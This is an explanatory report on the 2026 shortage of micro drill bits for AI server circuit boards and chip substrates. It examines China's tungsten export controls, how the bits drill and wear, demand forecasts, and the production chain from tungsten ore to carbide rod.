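# The 2026 shortage of micro drill bits for AI circuit boards and China's tungsten export controls

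## What was reported in November 2026, and what the drill bits are for

Manufacturers use micro drill bits, which are usually well under half a millimetre wide, to make holes in circuit boards. The bits are made of tungsten carbide, a very hard compound of tungsten and carbon, bound with cobalt. China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten, and in early November 2026 news reports blamed its restrictions on tungsten exports for a shortage of the bits. The reports said prices had multiplied, and headlines warned that the shortage was disrupting AI chip production.

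The Russian technology site 3DNews carried the story on 6 November and listed Japan, Taiwan, the United States and Europe as the places affected. Its account of prices and deliveries is second-hand, and it is unclear who published the story first or which companies and officials were its sources. Statements from companies that make the bits or buy the tungsten support some parts of the account better than others.

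The most direct of these statements come from Taiwan, and the earliest predates the headlines by a year. Topoint Technology makes micro drill bits and also drills boards for other companies. In November 2025 Wang and Chen, in *Topoint eyes chip drill shortage as AI boosts PCB, substrate demand*, reported for the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes that Topoint expected supply to stay short through 2026, even though it had recently added capacity. The company's explanation was strong demand from its customers. Tungsten came up three months later, when Topoint planned another price increase and gave the rising cost of tungsten carbide as the reason, as Wang and Kuo, in *Topoint plans second price hike in 1Q26 as tungsten price rises*, reported. So Topoint put the scarcity down to demand and the price down to tungsten, where the November headlines put both down to China. (Topoint sells the bits,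 of course, and has every reason to tell investors that customers want more than it can make.)

There is better evidence from Japan that tungsten itself was hard to get. 中财网's *中国对日稀有金属钨出口直接归零，日本产业界：实在心急* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of an August report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, describes an industrial drill maker in Nagano prefecture that could buy only about 30% of its usual tungsten. Several suppliers had told the firm in the spring that they were limiting orders. Its president said that customers kept ordering but the firm could not produce. The account does not mention AI demand or tie the firm to circuit boards. The same summary gives two price changes from June. Mitsubishi Materials raised its prices for intermediate tungsten products to more than three times their former level, and Sumitomo Electric raised its cutting tool prices, with the steepest increase taking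 one category to more than 1.6 times its old price. Higher tungsten prices had therefore reached finished tools, but the tools' prices rose much less.

The American evidence is easy to misread because "drill bit" covers very different tools. Mukherjee and Khan reported that shale drillers were paying more for oilfield bits, which can be up to 75% tungsten and typically cost at least $20,000 each. These bits have only tungsten in common with micro drill bits, but the metal became far more expensive for everyone. Its price rose from about $335 per metric ton unit (mtu, a pricing unit equal to 10 kilograms of tungsten trioxide) in early February 2025 to over $600 later that year. By the second quarter of 2026, the refined salt that traders use as the benchmark cost about $3,000 per mtu outside China, ten times its five-year average, according to Shah in *Edison explains*.

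Later in November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, that AI servers such as Nvidia's Rubin Ultra are moving towards boards with 78 layers of denser material, and that drill bits are wearing out ten times faster than normal. Such boards would increase demand for bits even if China exported tungsten freely.

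### Circuit boards, chip substrates and vias

A printed circuit board is the layered sheet of insulator and copper on which chips are mounted and wired together. Its raw material is laminate, a sheet of resin and glass cloth with copper foil on its faces. The manufacturer etches the foil into thin wires, stacks many of these sheets and presses them under heat into one panel. Wires on different layers can cross without touching, so a board with more layers has room for more connections.

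Vias connect those layers. A via is a hole through some or all of the layers, plated with copper. The board maker drills the hole, cleans the smeared resin off its wall, deposits a thin film of copper from a chemical bath and thickens the film with an electric current. The copper then carries power or signals between the wiring on whichever layers the design calls for. A large server board can have tens of thousands of these holes. The board maker drills them after pressing most of the layers together, so one broken bit or rough hole wall can ruin a panel that has already cost a good deal of money.

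The chip substrate is a smaller, finer board directly under the chip. The contacts on the underside of a large processor sit roughly a tenth of a millimetre apart, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense. The substrate connects to these contacts on its top face and spreads the connections out, layer by layer, to solder balls on its bottom face. These are closer to a millimetre apart, which the circuit board can handle. A typical substrate for a server processor has a stiff core of glass-reinforced resin, with layers of thin insulating film and fine copper wiring on both sides. The usual film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto, and the trade calls the product an ABF substrate.

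Suppliers of drilling equipment sell to the makers of both products. Wang (2026), in *Advanced PCB drilling faces growing demand from AI and high-speed applications*, reported that Topoint exhibited tools for ABF substrates and for two demanding board materials, quartz cloth and the plastic PTFE, at the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association's show in October 2026. At the same show, Tongtai, a Taiwanese machine tool company, exhibited camera-guided drilling machines and an unmanned drilling station for AI server boards and chip substrates. Kuo (2026), in *AI server demand lifts Tongtai drilling orders through 2027*, reported that Tongtai could already see orders for its drilling equipment through the end of 2027.

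### Which holes need a drill bit

Manufacturers make some holes with a drill and others with a laser, depending mainly on how deep the hole is and what it must pass through.

| Hole | Usual method |
|---|---|
| Via through the whole circuit board | Mechanical drill |
| Via through a block of inner board layers, later buried under others | Mechanical drill |
| Shallow via between neighbouring layers of a dense circuit board | Laser |
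| Via through the core of a chip substrate | Mechanical drill; a laser for some thin cores |
| Via through the thin films on either side of the core | Laser |
| Via through silicon | Plasma etching |

Lasers work very well for making holes in a substrate's films. Each film is only a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and the hole has to stop exactly at the copper underneath. An infrared laser burns away the resin but mostly reflects off the copper, so the cut stops there. A spinning drill could hardly stop so precisely, and a bit narrow enough for the smallest holes would be extremely fragile.

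In a thick board, drill bits work better than lasers. The hole may be several millimetres deep and pass through dozens of copper layers, which reflect the infrared beam. The glass cloth between them burns away at a different rate from the resin around it. A laser hole that deep tends to narrow towards the bottom and have a ragged wall. A carbide bit cuts copper, glass and resin in a single stroke and leaves a nearly straight hole that copper will plate evenly. A shortage of bits therefore affects the big multilayer boards in AI servers most. Substrates also depend on the bits, but mostly for their cores.

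Micro drill bits are used to make the substrates and boards that processors need, not the silicon itself, so the headlines' shorthand about "AI chips" is inaccurate (see the last row of the table). Chip factories pattern silicon with light, chemicals and plasma, and could keep making processors without any micro drill bits. But those processors would be unusable, because they would have no substrates to sit on and no boards to connect them to memory, power and each other. A bit shortage therefore threatens the supply of working AI servers at a stage after the chips are made.

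The shorthand also makes it easy to confuse the drill bit shortage with a different tungsten problem that involves the chips themselves. Factories use a gas, tungsten hexafluoride, to deposit the tungsten plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them. Some of the alarm earlier in the year was about this gas, including a June article in the South China Morning Post, *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026). A month later, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) wrote in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* that the gas remained available despite reports that Japanese producers were leaving the business. They were more worried about the raw material used to make it, and about the 18 to 24 months it takes to qualify a new source. The gas and the drill bits both start from tungsten that China largely controls, but different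 factories make them, so a shortage of one is not evidence of a shortage of the other.

### From ore to server

The bits reach the AI industry through a chain of seven links:

1. **Ore.** Mines extract tungsten ore and concentrate it.
2. **Ammonium paratungstate (APT).** Refiners turn the concentrate into this salt, the main form in which tungsten crosses borders.
3. **Tungsten and carbide powder.** Processors reduce APT to tungsten metal powder and heat that with carbon to make tungsten carbide.
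4. **Carbide rod.** Toolmakers or their suppliers mix the carbide with cobalt, press it and sinter it (fuse it by heat) into thin blanks.
5. **Drill bit.** Companies such as Topoint grind the rod into a bit, and coat some bits with a thin hard layer that slows wear.
6. **Circuit board or chip substrate.** Manufacturers drill the holes and plate them.
7. **Server.** Assemblers mount the chips and install the finished boards.

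A supply disruption at the top of this chain can take months to reach the bottom because each link holds some stock, and it may fade on the way if buyers find another source. According to 中财网, Chinese exports of APT to Japan fell to zero in January 2026, which affects the second link. The Nagano drill maker that could not fill its orders is three links further down, at the fifth. Ge (2026), in *China’s tungsten export controls on Japan are backfiring*, points out that tungsten is a small input by trade value but that Japan's car, machinery, electronics and semiconductor industries all rely on tools that contain it.

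### What caused the shortage, and did it cost any output?

These are the two questions that the evidence has to answer, and the November story treated both as settled.

China began restricting tungsten exports in February 2025, before Topoint forecast a long shortage of bits that November, but this sequence does little to establish the cause. Orders for AI servers were climbing over the same months, and either a lack of carbide rod or a surge in orders would delay deliveries. Machine use helps distinguish the two, because a company that cannot get rod has idle grinding machines, while one with too many orders has none to spare. In March 2026, Wang reported in *PCB drill bit maker Topoint sees tight supply of high-end coated drills* that Topoint's utilization had stayed above 90% and that it still could not fully meet demand for its best coated bits. That looks much more like too many orders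 than too little tungsten, at least for one large Taiwanese maker in one season. The Nagano firm looks like the opposite case. Both causes may well have contributed, to different degrees in different countries.

The effect on AI hardware is harder to establish, because "disruption" can mean several things. Board makers might pay more for bits and carry on as before, deliver late, or build fewer boards than they otherwise would have. Only the last certainly reduces the number of working servers, and it could happen even while total output was rising, if output would have risen faster with enough bits. I-Connect007 (2026), a trade publisher for the circuit board industry, declared on 24 November that a global shortage of boards had arrived, but boards can be scarce for reasons unrelated to drilling. In a column on the same site that day, the engineer Jan Pedersen discussed what a buyer should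 do when the laminate specified for a board is unavailable, and noted that even an ordinary six-layer board can be affected by competition for materials and capacity elsewhere in the industry. To attribute lost output to the bit shortage, one would need to find board makers that had the laminate, machines and orders but slowed or stopped production because they lacked drill bits.

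## How a micro drill bit works, and why AI server boards use so many

Board makers buy drill bits in bulk and replace or resharpen each one after a set number of holes. AI server boards use far more bits than ordinary boards do. *中信建投：AI PCB需求放量、高阶升级趋势明确 打开设备耗材新空间* (许, 籍 and 乔, 2026), a research note from the Chinese broker China Securities, gives three causes whose effects multiply: each board has more holes, each hole uses up more bits, and each bit wears out sooner.

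### Drilling one hole

A micro drill bit has a thick shank that the machine grips and a thin working end with two spiral grooves, called flutes, which carry the cuttings out of the hole. The solid core between the flutes, called the web, gives the bit its strength. At the tip, two cutting edges slope back from the chisel edge, a short, blunt ridge in the centre. Jinzhou Precision Technology, a large Chinese maker, sells standard circuit board bits from 6.5 mm wide down to 0.01 mm. The bits that matter most for AI boards are roughly 0.1 to 0.3 mm wide.

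Before drilling, an operator pins the board between two sacrificial sheets. The top one, usually thin aluminium, stops the bit's tip from skidding. The bottom one supports the underside, which the bit would otherwise tear on its way out. I-Connect007 compares this to drilling wood, which splinters at the back if nothing supports it.

The spindle then brings the bit up to speed. A narrow bit has to turn extremely fast, because each turn moves its cutting edges only a short distance. The cutting speed, which is the speed of the edge's outer corner through the material, is

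v = πDn / 1000

where D is the diameter in millimetres, n is the number of turns per minute and v is in metres per minute. For a 0.2 mm bit at 160,000 turns per minute, v is π × 0.2 × 160,000 / 1000, or about 100 metres per minute. That is only a brisk walking pace, and a 6 mm bit in a workshop drill reaches it at about 5,300 turns per minute. Nearer the centre of the bit the edge moves more slowly, and at the exact centre it does not move at all. The chisel edge therefore pushes material aside more than it cuts.

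The operator also sets the feed, the distance the bit advances in each turn. Zhou, Handschuh-Wang and Wang (2024), in *Deposition of Diamond Coatings on Ultrathin Microdrills for PCB Board Drilling*, ran 0.125 mm bits at 180,000 turns per minute and pushed them down at 25 mm per second, a feed of just over 0.008 mm per turn. At this rate, a bit goes through the 0.3 mm sheet they used in 36 turns, or 0.012 seconds.

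The feed rate and spindle speed must stay within a narrow range. According to the Japanese bit maker Union Tool, too fast a feed clogs the flutes and can chip the bit, while too slow a feed wears down the cutting edges because they rub against the board for longer. A slow spindle produces more frictional heat, and a fast one causes more wear.

As the bit descends, the flutes lift shavings of copper, resin and glass out of the hole, and a vacuum at the top sucks them away. The spindle then pulls the bit out and moves to the next position.

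Shavings have further to travel in a deep hole. They move more slowly along the flute, so those from the insulating layers pack together into large lumps, according to an article about Union Tool's coatings in the trade magazine AEI. Machines can avoid this by drilling in several strokes, known as peck drilling. The bit cuts part of the way down, withdraws to clear the flutes, and returns to cut a little deeper. Each extra stroke takes time. The depth of the strokes also has to suit the thickness of the board, and Union Tool lists badly chosen strokes among the causes of clogging and breakage.

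### How bits wear out and break

Most bits wear out gradually. Glass fibres and mineral grains in the board abrade the carbide, mainly at the chisel edge, which takes much of the downward force, and at the outer corners, which move fastest. Copper also sticks to the edges and makes them cut less cleanly. After enough holes, the tip becomes blunt and slightly narrower.

A worn bit makes worse holes long before it stops cutting. Union Tool lists defects such as undersized holes, rough walls, smeared resin and "nail heads", where an inner copper layer has spread at the edge of the hole like the head of a nail. Heat causes much of this damage. A blunt edge rubs more than it cuts, which heats the hole and makes the resin soften and smear over the copper. Union Tool's *Nail Heading* explains that the heat also makes the copper layers expand.

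These defects can cause problems when the hole is plated with copper. The new copper has to join the exposed edges of the inner layers, but if a smear is too thick for the cleaning step to remove, it insulates those edges. Plating on a rough wall comes out uneven, and its thin spots can crack when the board heats up and expands. *Simulation of Temperature Field in Micro-EDM Assisted Machining of Micro-Holes*, a paper on removing the copper with electric sparks instead of a drill, says that burrs can cause short circuits and that nail heads can leave a plated hole unable to conduct.

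Drilling too many holes with one bit can also make their position less accurate, according to Union Tool. On a crowded board, a hole that is off by a few hundredths of a millimetre can miss its copper pad or cut into a neighbouring wire. Board makers therefore replace bits while they can still drill.

Other bits break before they wear out. Union Tool describes two kinds of break. A sideways force can bend the bit until it snaps at the end of the flute, or jammed shavings can increase the torque until the bit twists apart, usually near the middle of the flute. A thicker web resists bending but leaves less room for shavings, so protecting a bit against one kind of break makes the other more likely.

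Long, thin bits bend very easily. If a machine grips a plain round rod at one end, a sideways force at the other end bends it by an amount proportional to

L³ / D⁴

where L is its free length and D its diameter. Compare a bit 0.3 mm wide and 3 mm long with one 0.2 mm wide and 6 mm long. The second is only twice as long and a third narrower, but the same force bends it about 40 times as far. (Real bits are weaker than plain rods, since the flutes remove some of the metal.) Even a slight wobble in the spindle matters at this scale. Union Tool recommends keeping it under 10 thousandths of a millimetre, and preferably under five for bits narrower than 0.3 mm.

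A micro drill bit can break under very little force. Zhou and colleagues bent 0.125 mm carbide bits until they broke. Chemical etching, done to prepare the bits for a diamond coating, had already weakened them. After the shortest etching, a bit broke at 0.34 newtons, roughly the weight of 35 grams, but bits with this treatment survived drilling. Longer etching reduced the breaking force to 0.26 or 0.21 newtons, and bits treated this way snapped while drilling circuit boards.

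They then compared three diamond coatings by drilling 300 holes with each in the 0.3 mm sheet, made of a resin common in chip substrates. A single layer of coarse diamond crystals began to peel within 50 holes, and a layer of finer crystals did little better. By the 300th hole, both bits were making irregular holes with burrs. A third coating, with a mixed layer of diamond and silicon carbide under the fine crystals, stayed on. The bit's cutting edges showed some wear after 300 holes, but the holes were still round and almost free of burrs. The team repeated the comparison with 0.8 mm bits, drilling 500 holes in a 0.8 mm board of glass and epoxy resin, and the same coating performed best. They judged the wear from microscope images and gave no figure for it.

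Researchers usually measure wear by the width of the worn strip behind the cutting edge. *Influence of Adhesive Strength, Fatigue Strength and Contact Mechanics* measured it after every 200 holes in a 2 mm board and stopped once the diamond coating had peeled off. Its bits turned only 24,000 times per minute, so the hole counts are a poor guide to factory drilling. Zhou and colleagues used realistic speeds, but their holes were shallow, less than two and a half times as deep as they were wide. Results like these are little help in predicting how long a bit will last in a thick server board.

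A broken bit can ruin a whole panel, so board makers tolerate very few breaks, and it makes sense to change bits early. The broker Zheshang Securities puts the breakage rate below 0.1% for ordinary boards and below 0.01% for dense multilayer boards and chip substrates, according to 智通财经's *浙商证券：AI浪潮驱动PCB景气 上游刀具迎量价齐升* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site.

### What AI server boards change

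The most obvious difference is the number of layers. Boards for traditional servers have 12 to 16, and boards for the new generation of AI servers have 24 to 40, according to Founder Securities in 智通财经's *方正证券：AI PCB钻针量价齐升 上游棒材国产化有望突破* (2026). Wang (2026) reported a move to 52 layers in *Taiwan CCL makers ride Nvidia's M9 shift*, and Stokel-Walker mentioned 78. More layers usually mean more vias, a thicker board and more copper to drill through.

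Engineers judge how hard a hole is to drill by its aspect ratio, which is its depth divided by its diameter. Altium's *PCB Design*, a guide from a maker of circuit design software, gives about 10:1 as the highest ratio to expect for drilled vias in a board of standard thickness, 1.57 mm. A 0.2 mm hole through a 5 mm board has a ratio of 25:1. The bit must be longer than the hole is deep, because it also passes through the top sheet and a little way into the bottom one.

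AI server boards need narrow holes because a big AI processor has thousands of closely spaced connections to the board, and wide holes would take up the space that the wiring needs. Designers would normally make the holes wider. Altium points out that the narrowest bits wear out faster and that a larger diameter saves money.

Demand has therefore shifted towards bits that were once a niche product. Before 2025 most demand was for bits that drill holes 0.3 mm wide or more, according to 价值目录's *PCB钻针的超级β* (2026), an investment site's summary of a note by Zhongtai Securities. Dingtai, the Chinese company with the largest share of the world market, made 13% of its bits narrower than 0.2 mm in the first half of 2022 and almost 30% in 2025. The share of long bits has grown even faster. Zheshang's analysts report that bits at least 30 times as long as they are wide rose from about 4% of Dingtai's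 total in the first quarter of 2026 to about 12% in August. Founder's analysts say few companies can supply such bits reliably. Guojin Securities sees AI boards moving towards bits no wider than 0.15 mm and at least 35 times as long, according to 智通财经's *国金证券：AI发展钻针需求大幅提升 从棒材、设计、涂层看“通胀”潜力* (2026).

A thick board wears out bits faster even if its material is no harder. The outer corner of a 0.2 mm bit travels 0.63 mm per turn. If the bit advances 0.01 mm per turn, it needs 157 turns to get through a standard board and 500 to get through a 5 mm one, so the corner scrapes through about 10 cm of material per hole in the standard board and 31 cm in the thick one. If wear depended only on this distance, a bit that lasted 1,000 holes in the standard board would last about 310 in the thick one. Wear also depends on heat and clogging, which both get worse with depth.

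A deep hole may take several bits, because the long bit it needs is too flexible to start the hole accurately. The board maker can start with a short, stiff bit and then deepen the hole with longer ones, which follow the same path. Union Tool recommends drilling twice when a board has many or thick copper layers, and Founder's analysts say that thicker boards need more bits per hole.

Manufacturers often stack several thin boards and drill them together, so that one stroke makes a hole in each. A 5 mm board may be as deep as the bit can go, which leaves no room for stacking. For hard materials and heavy copper, Union Tool advises stacking fewer boards and making fewer holes with each bit. Stacking fewer boards also slows drilling, because each stroke makes fewer holes.

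A fast signal may enter a via at the top of the board and leave it at an inner layer. The unused copper below that layer, called a stub, reflects part of the signal and distorts it. Manufacturers remove the stub by back-drilling, which means drilling into the plated hole from the other side with a slightly wider bit. DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器用PCB規格升級 帶動高階背鑽機需求爆發* (October 2026) reported surging demand for advanced back-drilling machines. Back-drilling adds a drilling pass for each stub removed and requires its own bits.

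The laminate is also changing. Electrical signals lose energy as they travel along a board, and faster signals lose more. The industry labels its low-loss laminates M7, M8, M9 and so on, and higher numbers generally mean lower losses. Manufacturers reduce the losses by using different resins, smoother copper, mineral fillers and purer glass. For M9, they can replace the ordinary glass cloth with quartz cloth, which is almost pure silica and harder to cut.

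Before the AI boom, *Effects of CCL inorganic filler on hole performance in PCB drilling process* (2018) had already noted that large amounts of filler shorten a bit's life and affect the quality of the hole. *Experimental study on micro-drills wear during high speed of drilling IC substrate* describes serious wear from the fillers in chip substrates, as well as the difficulty of drilling smaller, more closely spaced holes. Guojin's analysts say that Jinzhou redesigned the flutes of one series of bits because resin residue was left in holes drilled through quartz cloth.

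It is unclear how much this hardness affected production in 2026. In July, *Elite Material, TUC race ahead in AI CCL push* (Wang, 2026) reported that M7 and M8 were mainstream, while M9 and M10 were still in testing, with mass production expected in 2027 or 2028. According to 价值目录, however, Nvidia's Rubin servers entered full production in January 2026 using M9. By September Wang had also written about Nvidia's shift to M9, so some production may have started early. In June, Founder's analysts expected the real gap in high-end bits to appear only once board makers began mass production with the new materials. If they and Wang's July report are right, thick M7 and M8 boards accounted for most of the extra bits used in 2026, and most of M9's effect is still to come.

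### How long a bit lasts

According to one common set of figures, a bit lasts for about 1,000 holes in ordinary boards and 200 to 300 in the hardest new ones. It is unclear who measured this, or with which bits and boards. Zheshang's analysts give much higher numbers, about 3,000 uses per bit in the past and fewer than 800 now. The summary of their note doesn't mention a bit diameter, board thickness or test.

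The two sets of figures may differ because one counts holes per sharpening and the other counts holes over a bit's whole life. Board makers can have bits resharpened and use them again, so a bit that makes 1,000 holes per sharpening would make 3,000 over three rounds. At 250 holes per sharpening, it would make 750, which fits the figure of fewer than 800. This is only a guess, but both sets show a similar drop. One implies that bits last between a third and a fifth as long as before, and the other about a quarter.

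Stokel-Walker's figure, that bits are wearing out 10 times faster than normal, is at least twice as high as either. Its origin is unclear. It could come from comparing extremes, such as an easy board and the hardest M9 board, or it could refer to the number of bits a factory uses. If each bit lasts a quarter as long and each hole takes three bits instead of one, the factory uses 12 times as many bits for the same number of holes, although each bit wears only four times faster. Until it's clear what the figure measures, it isn't a sound basis for multiplying demand by 10.

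Board makers also have some choice in how long they use each bit. Union Tool's *Drilling Parameters* gives hole and resharpening counts as general guidance only, and says that hole quality should determine the actual limits. A board maker short of bits could use each one for longer and accept more rejected boards, while one with a strict customer might discard them sooner.

### From holes to bits

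The number of bits a board uses is

bits = holes × bits per hole ÷ tool life

where tool life is the number of holes a bit can drill before replacement or resharpening. The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real board.

| Holes in the board | Bits per hole | Tool life (holes) | Bits used |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 250 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 250 | 600 |

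The last row probably overstates the increase. A short bit that only starts the hole cuts through less material than the bit that finishes it, so it should last longer, and few boards would need three bits for every hole. But the example leaves out back-drilling and any increase in the number of holes.

The best-known forecast of how many bits AI servers will need appeared in October in *一根“绣花针”，打开百亿AI市场* (2026), from 央视财经, the business arm of China's state broadcaster. It cites brokers who expect AI servers to need 0.8 billion bits in 2026 and 3.92 billion in 2030. Two months earlier, 中财网's *AI算力拉动PCB钻针量价齐升* (2026) published the same numbers and the server shipments behind them, 3.1 million in 2026 and 6.5 million in 2030, and credited them to unnamed research. Zheshang's note uses the same shipment figures. All three seem to draw on one model, so their agreement should not increase confidence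 in the forecast.

Dividing bits by servers gives about 260 bits per server in 2026 and 600 in 2030. These numbers are close to the last two rows of the table, but they don't confirm the table's figures, because it describes one hypothetical board and a server contains several boards of different kinds. Total demand rises 4.9-fold over the period because the number of servers rises 2.1-fold and the number of bits used per server rises 2.3-fold.

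Such numbers depend on assumptions about how many servers companies will buy, how many holes each server contains, how many bits a hole takes, how long a bit lasts and when harder laminates arrive. 中财网 cites higher layer counts and shorter tool life in M8 and M9 as reasons for the growth, but gives neither a hole count nor a tool life, so readers cannot check the result against the formula. A fourfold drop in tool life alone would produce a larger increase than the 2.3-fold rise per server, so either much of the drop had already happened by 2026 or the model includes longer-lasting coated bits.

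The model also includes a rise in bit prices. Its forecast for the AI server drill bit market is 1.93 billion yuan in 2026 and 14.88 billion in 2030, which implies that the average price per bit rises from about 2.4 to 3.8 yuan.

Other forecasts are hard to reconcile with this one. Guojin's analysts cite Dingtai's share prospectus for a world market, covering every kind of circuit board, that grows from about 6 billion in 2025 to 10 billion in 2030. That is a third less than the 14.88 billion yuan forecast for AI servers alone. (The summary of Guojin's note gives the prospectus figures in dollars, but 中财网 gives the 2025 figure in yuan, which is far more plausible for a tool that costs a few yuan.)

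Debon Securities is much more bullish than the prospectus. It expects total demand to rise from 3.53 billion bits in 2025 to 10.36 billion in 2028, according to 智通财经's *德邦证券：AI服务器及PCB钻针耗材需求景气 头部厂商有望充分受益* (2026). That increase of 6.8 billion in three years is far more than the 3.92 billion that AI servers are expected to need in 2030. Debon must be counting many more bits per server, or a lot of demand from other equipment, such as network switches. Most of these brokers' notes also end with a list of shares to consider, so the brokers have little reason to be cautious about demand.

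Debon's analysts estimate that the industry could effectively supply 3.87 billion bits in 2025, about 10% more than it needed, and that supply will fall short by a billion in 2028. Yet in November 2025 Topoint was already predicting a long shortage. Both can be right if the spare capacity was in ordinary bits. A factory that can make plenty of short 0.3 mm bits does not necessarily have the carbide rod, grinding machines or experience to make a 0.15 mm bit that is 35 times as long as it is wide. Debon's analysts also describe the supply of high-end AI bits as tighter than the rest.

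## From tungsten ore to drill bit: the production steps and who controls them

China leads at nearly every step between the mine and the finished bit. The main exception is the carbide rod for the narrowest bits. Almost all of it comes from Japan, but the Japanese rod makers depend on Chinese tungsten.

### From ore to APT

Tungsten ore usually contains less than 1% tungsten. Mines crush it and separate out the heavy tungsten minerals to get a concentrate. Standard concentrate is 65% tungsten trioxide, or about half tungsten by weight.

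Refiners grind the concentrate and heat it with caustic soda or soda ash, often under pressure. The tungsten dissolves as sodium tungstate, while most of the iron, manganese and calcium stays behind as solids. Further chemical treatment removes silica, phosphorus, arsenic and molybdenum. A solvent or an ion-exchange resin then picks up the tungsten and releases it into an ammonia solution. As the refiner boils this solution down, ammonium paratungstate (APT) crystallises as a white powder that is about 70% tungsten. The powder must be very pure because traces of other elements can leave pores or weak spots in the finished carbide.

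China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025, or 79%, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026). Vietnam came next with 3,000 tonnes. *Will developments in China drive tungsten prices to new highs in 2026?* (2026), by the critical minerals consultancy Project Blue, puts China's share at over 75%. Project Blue estimates that Chinese mine output fell 10% from 2024 because of ageing mines, poorer ore and higher costs, while Saloum reports no change.

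China's share of refining is larger still, since it also imports more concentrate than any other country. China has over 90% of the world's smelting and processing capacity, according to a Shanghai Metals Market estimate cited by SunSirs, a Chinese commodity data company. In October 2026, the business news site China Money Network put China's share of refining at 86%. The first figure is for capacity, including any idle plants, and the second may be for output, which would explain the gap.

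Other countries can also process tungsten. The United States has had no commercial tungsten mine since 2015, but Saloum counts seven American companies that can turn concentrate, APT, oxide or scrap into powders or chemicals. However, these companies need material to process, and mines outside China produced only about 18,000 tonnes in 2025.

### From APT to carbide powder

Powder makers heat APT until the ammonia and water escape, leaving tungsten oxide. They spread the oxide in shallow trays and push these through a furnace full of hydrogen, at roughly 600 to 1,000°C. The hydrogen removes the oxygen:

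WO₃ + 3H₂ → W + 3H₂O

The steam from this reaction coarsens the powder by carrying tungsten from small grains to larger ones. To get a fine powder, the maker uses thin layers of oxide, a lower temperature and a strong flow of dry hydrogen that sweeps the steam away.

The next step is carburising. The maker mixes the metal powder with carbon black and heats it to around 1,300 to 1,600°C, until the grains have turned into carbide:

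W + C → WC

The carbide is about 94% tungsten by weight. The carbon content must be correct to within a fraction of a per cent, because too little causes a brittle compound to form later, when the carbide is combined with cobalt, and too much leaves specks of graphite.

According to the Zhongtai Securities note that 价值目录 summarises, this two-step route can only make grains as small as about 0.2 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), and the best drill rods need finer powder. A one-step route heats tungsten oxide with carbon to make the carbide directly. It skips the metal powder, which can clump or coarsen, so the grains can be as small as 0.03 µm. However, the process is harder to control and needs very uniform raw material. Zhongtai's analysts say Sumitomo Electric and the powder maker H.C. Starck have experience with the one-step route, and they expect it to determine which Chinese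 powder makers catch up. That forecast may be too simple, because a rod maker can still spoil a very fine powder in the furnace.

### From powder to rod

The rod maker mills the carbide with cobalt powder, which typically makes up 6 to 10% of the mix for micro drill bits. It adds a little vanadium or chromium carbide, and wax to hold the powder together. It then either dries the mixture into granules and presses them into rods, or forces a paste of the same ingredients through a die.

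At this stage the rods are as weak as chalk, and almost half of their volume is empty space. The sintering furnace first drives off the wax. The cobalt dissolves some of the carbide, then melts at about 1,300°C. The liquid pulls the grains together and fills the gaps between them, shrinking the rod by about a fifth in every direction. Makers of high-grade rods also apply high-pressure argon to the hot rods to close most of the remaining pores.

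Liquid cobalt also makes the carbide coarser, because small grains dissolve in it and their material settles on larger ones. The vanadium and chromium slow this growth but do not stop it. A rod must therefore stay in the furnace long enough to close its pores, but not so long that its grains become coarse. Achieving this in thousands of rods is much harder than achieving it in one.

### Why the narrowest bits need such good carbide

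A bit 0.15 mm wide may have a web only 50 µm thick. The coarse carbide in some mining tools has grains of about 5 µm, so about ten would fit across that web, compared with 250 grains of 0.2 µm.

The cutting edge works on an equally small scale. In the diamond coating experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the bits advanced just over 8 µm per turn, so each of the two cutting edges removed a layer about 4 µm thick. If a 2 µm grain falls out of an edge, the edge starts to tear the material, because the notch is half as deep as the layer is thick, compared with a twentieth for a 0.2 µm grain. Finer grains also have thinner films of cobalt between them, which makes the carbide harder and slower to wear.

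Pores matter because carbide is brittle, and a brittle material breaks at its worst flaw. The stress at which a crack starts to spread is roughly

σ = K / √(πa)

where K is the toughness of the material and a is half the width of the flaw. A pore four times as wide therefore halves the strength. Position and proportion count as well: a 10 µm pore would hardly affect the core of a 6 mm workshop drill, but it takes up a fifth of a 50 µm web.

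Long bits make this worse, because each bend pulls on any flaw near the surface. AI boards increasingly need bits that are both narrow and long, and these tolerate the least variation in the rod.

### Why a new rod supplier has to wait

A few good samples are weak evidence that a new drill bit is reliable enough. The breakage target for dense boards and chip substrates is below 0.01%, so if pores break even one bit in every 10,000, the product misses it. To be 95% sure that a new bit meets the target, a customer would have to use about 30,000 of them to the end of their lives without a break. This follows from a standard statistical rule that with no failures in n trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. The customer might also want to repeat the test for other diameters and laminates.

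The bit maker has to check that a new rod grinds well and gives consistent bits, and then the board maker has to approve the bits. Large board makers usually take at least 12 months to approve a new bit, according to 价值目录. That figure is not specific to changes of rod, and a board maker might move faster with a supplier it already trusts. But it has little reason to hurry, because a broken bit can be costly.

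A new rod supplier also needs time to build its plant and reach a steady yield. Jia Pang, a senior partner at the consultancy Frost & Sullivan in China, gave both reasons when the Chinese news agency Cailianshe asked him about replacing Japanese rods, according to *钻针，涨价预期升温*, a July report on the news site 凤凰网 (2026).

### Japanese rods and Chinese tungsten

China has over 70% of the world's capacity for cemented carbide (carbide bound with metal), according to a Shanghai Metals Market estimate that SunSirs cites. Most of that capacity makes much less demanding products than drill rods. 凤凰网 reported that Sumitomo Electric and other Japanese companies together supply about 30% of the drill rods that Chinese bit makers buy, and nearly all the rods for bits that are narrower than 0.2 mm or very long for their width. It did not say who measured these shares or for which year.

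Guangdong Dtech (Dingtai in Chinese), the world's largest bit maker, can evidently make plenty of bits from Chinese carbide rods, but it still needed Japanese ones in the first half of 2025. Its largest supplier in that period was an agent for Japanese rods, which accounted for 15.6% of its purchases, while its main Chinese supplier of tungsten carbide accounted for 9%. An agent for Japanese rods had also been its largest supplier in each of the three previous years.

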